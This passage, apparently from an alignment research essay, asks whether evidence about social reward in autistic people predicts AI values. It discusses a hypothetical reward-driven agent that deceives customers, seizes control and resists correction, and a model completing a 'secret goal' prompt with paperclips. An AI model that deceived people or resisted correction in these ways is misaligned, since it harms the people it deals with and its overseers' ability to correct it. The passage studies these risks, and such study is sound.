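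None of the seven measures covered reward, but differences in reward may have shrunk for the same reason. If so, combining an old study of reward with a new survey of values is risky, because the study might describe people with marked differences in reward while the survey describes people with slight ones. The effect of the broader diagnosis would then look like evidence that values are robust.

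People with profound autism are almost entirely missing from the research on values. Those with little or no speech could not easily take part in an interview, and those with an IQ under 50 would struggle to rate 24 stories about poisonings and accidents or to weigh 256 offers of money in a scanner. This group may include some of the people whose social rewards differ most, but nobody knows, because a person who can't speak or control their movements well may want company and be unable to show it.

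If researchers found unusual values in autistic people with intellectual disabilities, the cause might be greater difficulty learning rather than a difference in what they find rewarding. Comparing them with non-autistic people who have similar intellectual disabilities would help separate the two explanations. Researchers would also need tests that require little language. They could count how many times someone will press a key to see a face rather than a favourite object, then watch what the same person does when somebody nearby seems to be hurt, as in the toy hammer experiment.

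## Using what autistic people say about themselves

Researchers usually study social reward in autism by watching people, scanning them or scoring their answers. Many autistic people can also say what they want from others, and their accounts are directly relevant to the claim that autistic people find company less rewarding.

### Self-advocacy and the research question

Self-advocacy means that disabled people speak for themselves and take part in decisions about their lives, instead of leaving both to parents and professionals. Jim Sinclair, the writer whose encounter with a grieving person Kennett discussed, helped found Autism Network International, an early organisation run by autistic people. In a 1993 talk, *Don't Mourn for Us*, Sinclair told parents that no ordinary child was hidden behind the autism, so parents who wished it away were wishing for a different child.

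Sinclair also suggested in the talk that parents who reach out to a child, get no response and decide that the child cannot relate to people are relying on signals the child does not share. Sinclair thought these parents could make contact if they stopped taking those signals for granted. If so, when a child ignores a smile, researchers should ask what the smile means to the child and how the child tries to make contact, as well as whether the child is interested in people.

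Some researchers now plan their studies with autistic people. In the Academic Autism Spectrum Partnership in Research and Education, which began in the United States in 2006, autistic adults and academics choose research questions and design studies together. This can improve the measurements. Someone who dreads parties but loves playing chess with one friend may not know how to answer a question about enjoying "social occasions", and an autistic colleague is likely to spot the problem. Brain research has been slower to change, but Unruh and Mosconi now want researchers to compare brain responses with each person's experience of social interest and anxiety.

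Michelle Dawson, an autistic researcher who began reading autism research after facing discrimination at work, rejects the label of advocate in Conversations with Tyler's *Michelle Dawson on Autism and Atypicality (Ep. 46)* (2018). She accepts that autistic people do badly at describing the thoughts and feelings of animated triangles, the test that Livingston and colleagues used to identify poor theory of mind. But she suggests that autistic people may see the resemblance to a social scene while remembering that these are "just freaking triangles". Repeating the test with human actors would help check this.

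Dawson also points out that people smile for many reasons and describes research at MIT in which people gave genuine smiles when frustrated. This complicates experiments that treat a photograph of a smile as a reward.

### Testimony as evidence about motive

Jaswal and Akhtar (2018), in *Being versus appearing socially uninterested*, argue that researchers have been too quick to infer motives from behaviour. They discuss four behaviours that others have taken as signs of low social interest: making little eye contact, seldom pointing, repetitive movements such as hand-flapping, and echolalia (repeating other people's words). Each has other possible explanations. For example, looking away can help anyone concentrate, a child who has trouble coordinating movements may seldom point, and repeating a phrase can be a way of keeping a conversation going.

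They also argue that a person's social motivation depends partly on other people. Suppose a toddler looks away because eye contact is uncomfortable. If the parents conclude that the child wants to be left alone, they may talk and play with the child less, so the child has fewer chances to enjoy their company. Years later, a psychologist may notice that the child seldom approaches people and attribute this to a lack of interest that was there from the start.

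Their third objection is that many autistic people say they want relationships. Jaswal asks, in the University of Virginia's *Autistic People Do Want to Socialize, They May Just Show It Differently*, "why wouldn't we believe them?" One reason for caution is that almost everyone is under some pressure to say they want friends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of people who want more friends say yes when asked, and that 30% of people who don't want more friends also say yes. A "yes" is then 3 times as likely from someone who wants more friends, which raises a probability of 50% to 75%. A "no" is stronger evidence, 7 times as likely from someone who doesn't want more friends, because few people who want friends would deny it. An autistic person who reports being content alone therefore deserves at least as much belief as one who reports being lonely.

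Even so, a "yes" can be much better evidence than behaviour. If 60% of uninterested people avoid eye contact, and 50% of interested people who find it overwhelming do too, avoiding eye contact has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2.

The journal published Jaswal and Akhtar's article with replies from other researchers. In one, Mirko Uljarević and colleagues warned of "the dangers of counteracting an imprecise theory with even more imprecision". They have a point, because "social motivation" could mean wanting a close friend, enjoying a crowd or working for praise, and a person might have any one of these without the others. Livingston, Shah and Happé argued in support of the article that the effort autistic people put into compensating fits badly with a lack of social motivation. According to Medical Xpress (2019), many of the replies called for more systematic study of autistic people's perspectives,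 and Jaswal and Akhtar agreed.

The social motivation hypothesis predicts that social reward is weaker on average in autistic people, which can be true even if most of them want friends. Suppose that 95% of non-autistic people want friends, and that the strength of this wish follows a normal curve. If the autistic group's curve were lower by 0.4 standard deviations, about the size of the difference in the largest scanning study, 89% of autistic people would still want friends. The hypothesis is therefore consistent with dozens of memoirs by autistic people who longed for company. Those memoirs refute the claim that autistic people in general lack social interest, but to detect a modest difference in its strength, researchers need to ask both groups the same questions.

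The hypothesis has also influenced treatment. *Anti-ableism and scientific accuracy in autism research* describes attempts to make social contact more rewarding for autistic people, for example by giving them the hormone oxytocin, which had no effect or a negative one in several studies. These results would count against the hypothesis only if oxytocin reliably makes company more rewarding. But if a child already wants company but finds it overwhelming, treatment meant to increase the child's interest doesn't address the difficulty.

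People's testimony is better evidence about what they value than about the rewards that produced those values, because nobody can observe their own reward function. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. They said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position. Similarly, someone can know that they want friends without knowing whether the wish comes from an innate drive or from growing up among people who pity those without friends.

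### A claim about status

In *Why Autistic Sociality is Different*, Caldwell-Harris and Schwartz (2023) use testimony from memoirs, advice books, online forums and TikTok to propose a narrower difference. They suggest that autistic people are less interested in competing for social status, which includes paying less attention to it and feeling uncomfortable with hierarchy. In one example, Liane Holliday Willey recalls in her memoir being thrilled when a group of popular girls invited her to the shopping mall. When they arrived, the girls got out of her car and told her when to come back and drive them home.

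That story suggests she misread the girls' motives, not that she was indifferent to being liked. Other examples fit the proposal better. One forum user disliked workplace gossip and found it hard to tell the lies it required, and another saw no reason to follow a rule just because everyone else did.

Caldwell-Harris and Schwartz acknowledge evidence against a simple contrast between autistic and non-autistic people. Some autistic people want to join the military and seem comfortable with its hierarchy, and forum users who do not mention being autistic also complain about bosses and pointless rules. The sample is also weak, because they deliberately chose well-known writers who were easy to find in English, and a book that tells autistic readers they are more honest than other people may sell well even if it is wrong.

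Some of the testimony is also about other people's motives. Star Ford's *A Field Guide to Earthlings*, for example, advises autistic readers to substitute "strategic ally" when non-autistic people say "friend". Ford may be right about some friendships. But a writer who infers from small talk that non-autistic people are always competing makes much the same leap as a psychologist who infers from averted eyes that an autistic child is uninterested.

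Caldwell-Harris and Schwartz found no direct research on status-seeking in autism, so they turned to related studies. In interviews, some autistic teenagers said they did not want to be "cool". Some found the rules of coolness confusing or unpredictable, while others preferred to be true to themselves. In an experiment where children judged the lengths of lines, autistic children were much less likely than others to go along with a wrong answer. But when adults had to remember which words they had seen, autistic adults changed their answers as often as others did. Caldwell-Harris and Schwartz suggest that it is reasonable to trust four other people when one's memory is uncertain, but not when the lines are in plain view.

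Reduced status-seeking in autistic people could have several causes. They may find social rewards weaker in general, or their intense interests may leave little attention for the social hierarchy. They may also reason more deliberately, or have a stronger wish to deal with others as equals. Reduced status-seeking would be an example of what the robustness and dependence arguments assume only if it came from weaker social reward. If autistic people find treating others as equals more rewarding than non-autistic people do, their social rewards differ in kind and may be just as strong.

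Researchers could test the claim directly by paying people a fixed amount to play a simple game and showing half of them a table of everyone's ranks. People who care about status should try harder when they can see the table, and perhaps harder still when it includes names. If autistic players did not try harder but could report their rank accurately afterwards, a failure to notice status could not explain the result.

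### The double empathy problem

Autistic and non-autistic people often misunderstand each other. In 2012 the British sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that this happens because each has trouble imagining the other's experience, though people usually blame only the autistic person. He called this the double empathy problem, and researchers have begun to test the idea. It suggests that two autistic people should understand each other fairly well, whereas if autistic people simply lack the skills to communicate, two of them together should do worst of all.

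Crompton, Ropar and colleagues (2020) tested these predictions in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective*. They arranged 72 adults in nine chains of eight. Three chains were entirely autistic, three were entirely non-autistic, and three alternated between autistic and non-autistic people. A researcher told a story to the first person in each chain, who retold it to the second, and so on. The researchers counted how many details survived each retelling.

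| Chain | Prediction if autistic people lack communication skills | Prediction if mismatch is the problem | Result in 2020 | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All non-autistic | Loses least | Loses little | Lost less than the mixed chains | No reliable difference |
| Mixed | In between | Loses most | Lost details fastest | No reliable difference |
| All autistic | Loses most | Loses little | Much like the non-autistic chains | No reliable difference |

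The 2020 result was what Milton's account predicts, but three chains of each kind is very few, because one forgetful person affects everyone later in the chain. If each person passes on 90% of what they hear, 43% of the story survives eight retellings. If one of the eight passes on only half, 24% survives. One such person in the three mixed chains would lower their average from 43% to 37%, even if mismatch had no effect.

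Crompton's team therefore repeated the experiment with 311 people. Salvesen Mindroom's *Communication between autistic and non autistic people* (2024) lists it as a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before the results were in. The journal therefore could not reject the study over a disappointing result, and the researchers could not quietly change their hypothesis to fit the data. This time the three kinds of chain did not differ reliably in how much of the story they passed on. The University of Edinburgh's *Study sheds light on how autistic people communicate* (2025) concludes that autistic and non-autistic people communicate differently but just as successfully.

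The larger study is better evidence, so the 2020 finding about mixed chains was probably a fluke or an overestimate. It also counts against the idea that autistic people lack the skills to communicate, since the autistic chains did no worse than the non-autistic ones. But 311 people make only a few dozen chains, so the study could have missed a modest difference. The task also may not be a good test of Milton's idea. He was mainly concerned with how people understand each other's feelings and intentions, and someone can repeat a story accurately without knowing whether the listener is bored.

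The findings about rapport held up better. Edinburgh Neuroscience's *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025) reports that mixed pairs again had lower rapport. Non-autistic people preferred interacting with each other, and autistic people preferred learning from each other. Rapport was better among people who knew whether their partner was autistic. A later post by Crompton, *It seems that it is not just whether someone is Autistic*, suggests that an interaction's success depends on more than whether someone is autistic. In an earlier interview study by the same team, an autistic participant said of being with autistic people, "I never realised everybody felt as happy as I do".

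If rapport depends on who is talking to whom, social reward may too. At the US rate of 1 in 31, a school class of 30 contains about one autistic child, so nearly all of that child's conversations at school are with non-autistic children. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any child gets a reward of 1 from talking to a similar child and 0.5 from talking to a dissimilar one. The autistic child will mostly get 0.5 and the others will mostly get 1. A researcher might conclude that the autistic child has a weaker social reward function, even though all the children have the same one. Scanning studies could test this by letting participants expect a reward from someone they have met and like, autistic or not, instead of from a stranger in a photograph.

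### Whose testimony

Autistic people who write memoirs or post on forums are not typical of autistic people in general. Some families of people with high support needs object when such writers appear to speak for everyone. The National Council on Severe Autism, which represents this view in the United States, argues that an articulate adult with a job may know little about the life of someone who cannot speak, injures themselves and will always need care. Self-advocates answer that parents are not their children either, and can misread a child they love.

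Both objections have some force, and neither group's account can replace evidence from the people concerned.

Parents see their children every day and notice things that a visiting researcher could not, but they too have to infer motives from behaviour. Dawson warns against assuming that the most unusual people must be the worst off in every respect. She notes that there is no workable definition of autism's severity, and that nobody would conclude that a blind lawyer is only mildly blind because she is successful. Likewise, a person who does not speak may want company as much as anyone.

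Another problem is that testimony attributed to people who do not speak may not be in their own words. Some of the accounts that Jaswal and Akhtar cite come from a book edited by Douglas Biklen, who promoted facilitated communication, a method in which a helper supports a disabled person's hand or arm while they type. In controlled tests in the 1990s, the helpers were usually choosing the words, generally without realising it. Some people who began with this method later learned to type without being touched, and their words are much better evidence. Where a helper is still involved, researchers should first check that the person can answer a question the helper has not heard.

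### Autistic people as stand-ins for machines

Using autistic people to learn about AI carries its own risk, because writers have often compared autistic people with machines. In *The Blank Slate* (2002), the psychologist Steven Pinker grouped them with robots and chimpanzees as reminders that learning a culture requires innate equipment. In *On not being human* (2007), Morton Ann Gernsbacher, also a psychologist, criticised the habit of describing autistic people as less than fully human.

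In *Automating Autism* (2020), Os Keyes examined how AI researchers write about autism when they design systems for autistic people. Keyes found that they often portray autistic people in dehumanising ways, and argued that the usual approaches to AI ethics miss this harm. People using those approaches check whether a system treats people fairly, but tend to take for granted that everyone involved already counts as a person. Engineers who assume that autistic people have little social life or judgement of their own may see no need to ask them what a system should do.

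Such attitudes exist outside AI research too. Eilidh Cage and colleagues surveyed non-autistic people for *Understanding, attitudes and dehumanisation towards autistic people* (2018) and found that respondents tended to deny autistic people some of the traits thought to set humans apart from animals. A survey cannot show that comparing autistic people to machines causes these attitudes, but writers have reason not to reinforce them.

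The arguments about AI values do not require autistic people to resemble machines. The robustness argument could start from how much people of every kind vary in how rewarding they find company. Researchers could then measure social reward in a large group of autistic and non-autistic people and see whether those who find company less rewarding care less about others. This would be more respectful, and it would also be better science, because the average difference between autistic and non-autistic people is small compared with the variation within each group.

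Writers who want to use autism as evidence should say which autistic people they mean and which reward they think differs, and should let autistic researchers challenge the premise before building on it. They should describe results in the same terms whichever group does better. Critics felt that Hu and colleagues failed to do this when autistic participants turned down morally tainted money. Writers should also never draw conclusions about autistic people from how an AI behaves. If an AI trained without social rewards turned out to be callous, that would not be evidence that autistic people are callous.

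## Carrying a finding about humans over to an AI with a different reward structure

Suppose better studies support the robustness argument by finding that autistic people whose social rewards really are weaker than usual care about honesty and other people's suffering as much as anyone does. Whether that is a reason to expect the same of an AI depends on how the AI learns. Some AIs learn from human writing first and from reward later, while others may learn almost entirely from reward.

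### Three learners compared

In textbook reinforcement learning, reward comes from outside the learner and follows a fixed rule. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* lists four ways in which human reward is different:

1. It is internal. A smile is only an event in the world, and the brain has to work out how rewarding it is.
2. It has many components, including food, water, sleep, sex, parental care, affection and social recognition.
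3. Much of it is satiable. Water is very rewarding to a thirsty person but not to someone who has just had plenty.
4. It changes over a lifetime and from one social setting to another.

The table compares human reward with the training of language models and of agents that learn mainly from reward. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, propose such agents in the chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. The agents would learn mostly from the results of their own actions, and their rewards could come from almost any quantity a computer can record, such as profit, exam results or energy consumption.

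| | Human | Language model | Agent trained mainly by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of reward | Circuits in the brain | Scores that the training program calculates | Whatever signals the developer connects |
| Components | Many | A prediction penalty, then scores from raters, other models and automatic checks | One or a few, perhaps combined by a network |
| Satiable? | Often | Usually not, since one good score does not lower the next | Only if the developer makes it so |
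| Change over time | Across life stages and settings | Between stages of training, which usually ends before use | Fixed, or adjusted as users give feedback |
| Place of other people | Innate social rewards | Ratings of its answers | Only what the developer includes, such as a user's satisfaction |
| Human culture | From birth, through other people | From text, before most of the reward | Late or never |

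Developers are already working on the third kind. In April 2026 Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, announced an investment in Ineffable Intelligence, which Silver founded to build agents that learn beyond the limits of human data. Huang and Lin, who are also investors, describe the plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation." Their investment gives them a reason to make the plan sound bold.

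Satiability may matter a lot for safety. In a well-known thought experiment, someone tells a very capable AI to make paperclips, and it turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* suggests that an agent with satiable drives would get less and less reward from doing this. If each million paperclips brought half as much reward as the million before, the total could never exceed twice the reward for the first million, and the agent would soon have little to gain by taking risks for more. Some motives may also be easy to satisfy from the start. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of an AI that wants a high score from a grader, which a developer could simply grant.

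The same feature complicates the evidence from autism. One person may enjoy the first hour of a party as much as anyone but have had enough by the second, while another finds all of it mildly dull. A single measure of the strength of social reward could give both people the same score. But the first person's social rewards are strong and fade early, so their values would not be evidence about minds with weak social rewards.

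Human reward can also attach to things a person has learned, though the best-understood example of this kind of learning comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises the song of an older tutor. When it later practises alone, its dopamine neurons fire in bursts if a note comes out better than expected and go quiet if it comes out worse. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* suggests that people may learn cultural and aesthetic values from mentors similarly. If so, a child might need only enough social reward to pick up a standard, and would then find meeting it rewarding in itself. But the bird's brain already has wiring that connects its memory of the song to dopamine, whereas an AI could model human standards very well and have nothing connecting that model to its reward.

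### An agent that learns from a bank balance

In the exchange with Cannell, Byrnes described a developer who wants an AI to make her as much money as possible. She rewards it for satisfying its curiosity and for every increase in her bank balance. One way to write the reward at each step is

*r* = *aC* + *b*(*B*new − *B*old)

where *C* is how much the agent has just learned, *B* is the balance, and *a* and *b* are weights that the developer chooses. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the second term adds up to *b* times the final balance minus the starting balance. How the money arrived makes no difference. A thousand pounds from selling a good product counts exactly as much as a thousand pounds from tricking a pensioner.

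Curiosity would probably lead this agent to learn a lot about people, including which customers are lonely and what they like to hear. But nothing in the formula makes their loneliness bad. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes gives the example of Ahmed, a man queuing for ice cream. A learner without social drives can work out what Ahmed wants and that queuing is how to get it, but gains no motive to queue unless it already wants ice cream. Most people also feel some urge to copy others, and would feel a stronger urge to copy Ahmed if they liked him.

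The agent might still be honest nearly all the time, because cheated customers don't come back. Byrnes warned against taking comfort from this, because someone who cooperates in the 95% of cases where it benefits them may or may not cooperate in the other 5%. People tend to assume they will, because most people they know have innate social drives. Cannell agreed that this particular agent would be a disaster, since once it was more capable than people, its best move would be to take control of the account. He doubted that anyone would get a powerful agent from such a simple reward without relying mainly on curiosity or something similar, but the reward formula already includes curiosity.

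Autistic people with weak social rewards are very different from this agent. According to Chevallier and colleagues, these people's attachment to their parents is intact. They also feel pain and spend years depending on other people, as everyone does. The agent has no such attachment, pain or dependence. It lacks most human rewards, and some of the rewards it has instead are foreign to any animal. Byrnes describes the rewards that Silver and Sutton propose as "way outside the human distribution".

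The bank-balance agent's values need not follow its reward exactly, though. Byrnes points out that many people refuse to try an addictive drug even though they would find it extremely rewarding. Some people with an opioid addiction even take naltrexone, a medicine that blocks the drug's effect. They act on what they have learned to want rather than what their reward function would favour, and they change the reward to match. An agent that had somehow acquired decent values early might protect them in the same way, but so might an agent with bad values, which would then resist its developer's attempts to correct it.

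### Extending the line to zero

The dependence argument and the robustness argument both extend a trend from people to an AI with no social reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers measure the strength of social reward in 400 people on a scale where 1 is the average and 0 means that other people's reactions have no effect at all. The spread of the scores is 0.1. They also measure how much each person values honesty, and fit a straight line to the results. People with equal social rewards will still differ in how much they value honesty, and the typical size of those differences is the residual spread, *s*. The standard error of the fitted average at reward strength *x* is

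*s* × √(1/400 + (*x* − 1)²/(400 × 0.1²))

The first term under the square root comes from uncertainty about the height of the line and is the same everywhere. The second comes from uncertainty about the slope and grows with distance from the people in the study.

| Strength of social reward | Distance below the average, in standard deviations | Standard error, as a multiple of *s* |
|---|---|---|
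| 1.0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.50 |

The estimate is ten times less certain at zero than at the average. Even if the fitted line were flat, the 95% margin of error at zero would be about one residual spread in either direction. A mind without social reward might therefore value honesty so much less that a randomly chosen ordinary person would score higher than it 76% of the time. The researchers would need about 40,000 people to make the estimate at zero as precise as the current estimate at the average.

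Including autistic people would widen the range only slightly. The largest group difference in wanting that Baumeister and colleagues found was 0.44 standard deviations, which would put the average autistic person at about 0.96 on this scale.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed spread. If people's social rewards had a spread of 0.3, the standard error at zero would be only 0.17*s*. Nobody knows the actual spread, because the available measures have no true zero. A questionnaire or a brain scan can rank people, but it can't show how far any of them is from having no social reward. Measurement noise also flattens the fitted slope. If half of the measured variation in reward were noise, the slope would be only about half as steep as the real one, and recruiting more people would not fix this.

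All of this assumes that the line stays straight. In the earlier example, where approval for owning up was worth 6 and embarrassment counted for 4 against it, a child owns up as long as approval is worth more than 4, or 0.67 of the usual amount. With a spread of 0.1, only about one child in 2,300 would fall below this threshold, so in a sample of 400, every child would probably own up. The fitted line would then be flat and would predict full honesty at zero reward, when in fact no child would own up. Since the children all behaved the same way, *s* would be zero, and so would the calculated margin of error.

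Byrnes's later work gives a reason to expect such a threshold. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he traces his own scrupulous honesty to a non-social drive, the dislike of being confused. People who hate confusion admire those who explain things clearly, and their approval reward then makes them proud to explain things clearly themselves. On this account, someone with a weak approval reward and a strong dislike of confusion could be very honest. Without any approval reward, the bank-balance agent would have reason to avoid being confused but would take no pride in sparing others from confusion. Byrnes is still unsure how the steps fit together in the brain.

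The curve could also bend the other way. When social reward is very weak, another motive, such as the love of order that McGeer described, might take over and restore the values. An AI would benefit only if it had that motive.

Finding that people's values change noticeably with small differences in social reward would be more useful for understanding AI than finding that they don't. It would show that reward can shape values in at least one kind of learner, which would be a warning about learners with stranger rewards. A finding of no change would apply only to the range of rewards studied, and an AI with no social reward lies outside that range.

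### Whether people differ enough to be informative

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, gave an evolutionary reason to think that human minds cover a very small range. His argument in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) goes roughly like this:

1. A complex biological mechanism needs many genes that work together.
2. Suppose that a mechanism needs six genes and that each is present, independently, in 10% of the population. Only 0.1⁶, or one person in a million, has all six.
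3. Each gene then brings almost no advantage, so natural selection does not spread it unless the others are already common.
4. So in a species that reproduces sexually, nearly everyone has the same complex mechanisms. People differ in small ways, for example in single genes, and sometimes a mutation breaks a mechanism altogether.

This supports Byrnes's suspicion that autistic people have the usual reward circuits at unusual settings. Engineers face no such limit, because they can change many parts of a design at once, so a finding about autistic people might have no bearing on a machine of another design.

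Readers of the post raised several objections. One was that some species of wasp have two kinds of male, one with wings and one with fighting jaws, so two complex designs can exist side by side. The usual answer is that every male carries the genes for both and develops into one or the other, as happens with the two sexes. Another reader pointed out that a gene can spread even if the gene it depends on is present in only 20% of the population, though selection for it is five times weaker. A third noted that people can share the machinery for pity and still differ in how much they feel, from a great deal to none. These are fair points about how much people vary, and the last suggests that small changes to shared machinery can have large effects on values, but none of them shows that a bank-balance agent falls within the human range.

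A finding about humans can still bear on a very different learner if the explanation behind it applies to both. Biologists study reward in fruit flies partly because flies and people share some principles of learning. If research on autistic people showed how a value survives with little social reward, for instance because a learned standard becomes rewarding in itself, engineers could check whether a given AI has anything that works in a similar way. To learn this, researchers would have to trace how autistic people's values develop, not just compare average questionnaire scores.

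Yudkowsky's argument is also about genes. It leaves open how much of what people value comes from culture, which a machine can absorb without human genes.

### What a language model gets from culture

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes a proposal to divide human values into three parts: values that humans share with other mammals, human cognition, and the products of social and cultural evolution. Autistic people have all three, with a possible difference in the first. A language model has no mammalian drives, but its training text is full of the products of social and cultural evolution. An agent that learns only from its own experience may have neither the drives nor the cultural material.

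Shared culture makes it harder to tell how much reward matters, but it can be encouraging when the finding is carried over to a language model. The earlier invented numbers assumed a 50% chance that values are robust and, if they are not, a 50% chance that culture makes up the difference. After a match between autistic and non-autistic people, there is a 60% chance that values are robust, a 33% chance that culture made up the difference, and a 7% chance of coincidence. For an agent with no human culture, only robust values are encouraging, and the match raises their probability from 50% to 60%. For a language model, the first two explanations are both encouraging, and the match raises their combined probability from 75% to 93%. The result for a language model holds only if culture works on it as it works on a child.

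Some evidence suggests that language models take on human character from text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, because predicting what a person will write next requires some model of that person's beliefs and aims. They propose that post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the helpful assistant. They work at Anthropic and draw many of their examples from Claude. One version of Claude, when asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. There is no obvious reason for post-training to teach either habit, but a model could easily pick up both from learning to predict human writing.

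Evidence from inside the networks supports the same conclusion. Researchers can find patterns of activity that appear when a model processes text about someone sarcastic, secretive or flattering. If they add one of these patterns while the assistant is answering, the assistant shows the same trait. The model apparently uses the same internal concepts for the assistant's character as for characters in text.

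Culture includes bad characters as well as good ones. Researchers once began Claude's reasoning with words about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and Claude completed the sentence with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training gave Claude any such goal. The answer more likely came from the large amount of writing about AIs that want to make paperclips. Children also hear stories about thieves, but their parents make it clear which characters to copy.

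Imitation also works differently in text prediction than in growing up among people. A child who watches a friend skateboard learns to predict what the friend will do, but this doesn't move the child's own legs, and the child still has to want to join in. Pretraining, as Byrnes explains, turns observation directly into behaviour. When the model learns that a certain word comes next, it also becomes more likely to produce that word, without having to admire the writer or want anything.

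This could make culture either more or less powerful in a language model. A child with weak social rewards may take in less culture, but a weak or missing social reward can't stop a language model from taking it in. In that respect, the model might pick up human habits more reliably than any child does. Byrnes accepts that a language model's apparent kindness is some evidence of actual kindness, because the model inherits its tendencies from people, most of whom are not sociopaths.

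A model learns from text without experiencing any of the consequences. A child who blames the cat for a broken cup may feel bad when a parent looks hurt, but the model has no such experience. It learns how both honest people and liars behave, and something else has to determine which it will resemble. Social reward helps determine this for the child, as post-training does for the model. Evidence that autistic children acquire values from culture therefore supports the claim that culture contains enough to teach those values, but it is much weaker support for the claim that a model will adopt them.

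Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the assistant character explains. The network may have no aims of its own and only work out what the character would do, or it may have its own aims and play the character because that serves them. In the second case, humanlike values in the character would be little reassurance. Later training could also weaken whatever humanlike values the model learned from its training text. Byrnes says that models behave more ruthlessly as more of their ability comes from reinforcement learning, a claim that training experiments can test.

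### Human reward as a target

If strange rewards are the problem, developers could try to use human ones. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin considers one version of this idea, in which an AI learns what a person's reward function favours and then promotes it. Butlin proposes testing any such target by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it.

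Human reward does fairly well at first. A high-reward life would include plenty of food, good relationships and little physical suffering. It might seem to leave out knowledge and achievement, but some researchers think that progress in learning is itself rewarding, which would bring those back in. Butlin then gives three reasons for doubt:

- In standard theory the learner receives its reward from outside, so a strict reading makes the learner a small agent inside the brain. Direct stimulation of the brain could then produce a "high-reward life".
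- If pleasure is the same thing as reward, a lifetime of pleasant simulated experiences would score very well, and many philosophers deny that such a life would be good.
- People seem to learn values through several systems. If these use different reward functions, nobody has a single one, and reinforcement learning may not be a good model of human choice at all.

The last doubt also affects the argument from autism, which treats the strength of a person's social reward as a single quantity. If several systems each assign a different reward to a smile, a person could be low on one and high on another, and there would be no clear single scale along which to extrapolate from ordinary people to an AI. The test is also about individuals. A good life for someone who finds company exhausting may include less of it than average, and an AI that promoted the average person's rewards would serve them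 badly.

The other version is to build human social drives into the AI. Byrnes is working on this, but in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he warns against simply copying them. These drives have always come with a human body, culture and speed of thought, so they might lead to different behaviour in a machine. He also thinks that a powerful AI with sympathy reward alone might keep everyone permanently drugged to maximise their pleasure, since it would have no approval reward to restrain it. The AI would also need a way to recognise whose feelings count. People have innate detectors for faces and voices, which usually pick out other people but can also make someone feel sorry for a teddy bear.

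### How human-like an AI needs to be

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has since joined Anthropic, questions whether safe AIs need human values. His *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of alien drives, that the world such AIs most want will have no value to humans, and that superintelligent ones will be able to get it.

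Carlsmith thinks the first claim is plausible but less certain than they suppose. Evolution could not have made people want to maximise their number of descendants as such, because early humans had no concept of that. A language model learns concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early in training, so they are more likely to shape its motives. He admits that a model can understand honesty without caring about it.

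Carlsmith's main reply is that an AI doesn't have to want the same future as we do, as long as it follows instructions and reliably refuses to deceive people, resist shutdown or seize power. Whether it refuses depends on four things: how satisfied it is with its best permitted option, how averse it is to the forbidden action itself, how much it fears failing, and how much it wants the power it could gain. An AI with odd desires would be safe if the first three outweighed the fourth. Carlsmith compares this with image classifiers, which make some mistakes no human would make but can still be reliable enough for practical use.

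On this view, it matters less whether people care about the same things than whether they keep to a prohibition when they would gain by breaking it. The nearest evidence from autism is the refusal of money tied to harming animals in Hu and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that people can refuse firmly without an audience. But sympathy for the animals may have motivated the refusal, so the experiment doesn't show that people can refuse without any social reward.

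Carlsmith concedes that alien motives would make an AI's behaviour in new situations harder to predict. An AI that refuses to lie might still gain power in other ways, and a developer can't list them all in advance. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives in AIs that are smarter than people.

Human evidence may also fail to carry over because an AI could be far more powerful than the people around it. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed. He worries that this works only because he could conceivably be caught. A far more capable AI could make plans with no such risk, and its honesty might then disappear. He also sees a case for optimism, because his shame seems to come more from pride in being honest than from fear of anyone's reaction. He concludes that such motives can survive a great imbalance of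 power, but only if the drives behind them are set up correctly. Experiments on autistic people provide little evidence about this. The participants in Hu and colleagues' study were tempted only with small sums, and they lived among people as powerful as themselves.

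## Testing the effect of reward on values in AI systems themselves

Developers can copy a partly trained language model, reward the two copies for different things, and compare how they behave. This is close to raising the same child twice with different innate rewards, which nobody can do. Both copies have learned from the same text, so any difference too large to be chance must come from the reward. Comparing autistic and non-autistic people can't isolate the effect of reward, because they also differ in what they notice and how others have treated them. Developers can also set a reward to zero instead of extrapolating from people whose rewards are close to average.

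Two training runs with the same reward can still turn out differently by chance, for example because the training examples come in a different order. Researchers should therefore repeat the training several times for each condition. Asking one model thousands of questions doesn't solve the problem, just as questioning one autistic person at length wouldn't show what autistic people in general are like. But training is expensive, and some of the most informative experiments had only one run per condition.

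### Reversing the reward

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) came close to changing only the reward. They trained small models from the openly available Llama and Qwen families and tracked the models' opinions with 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. A larger model classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

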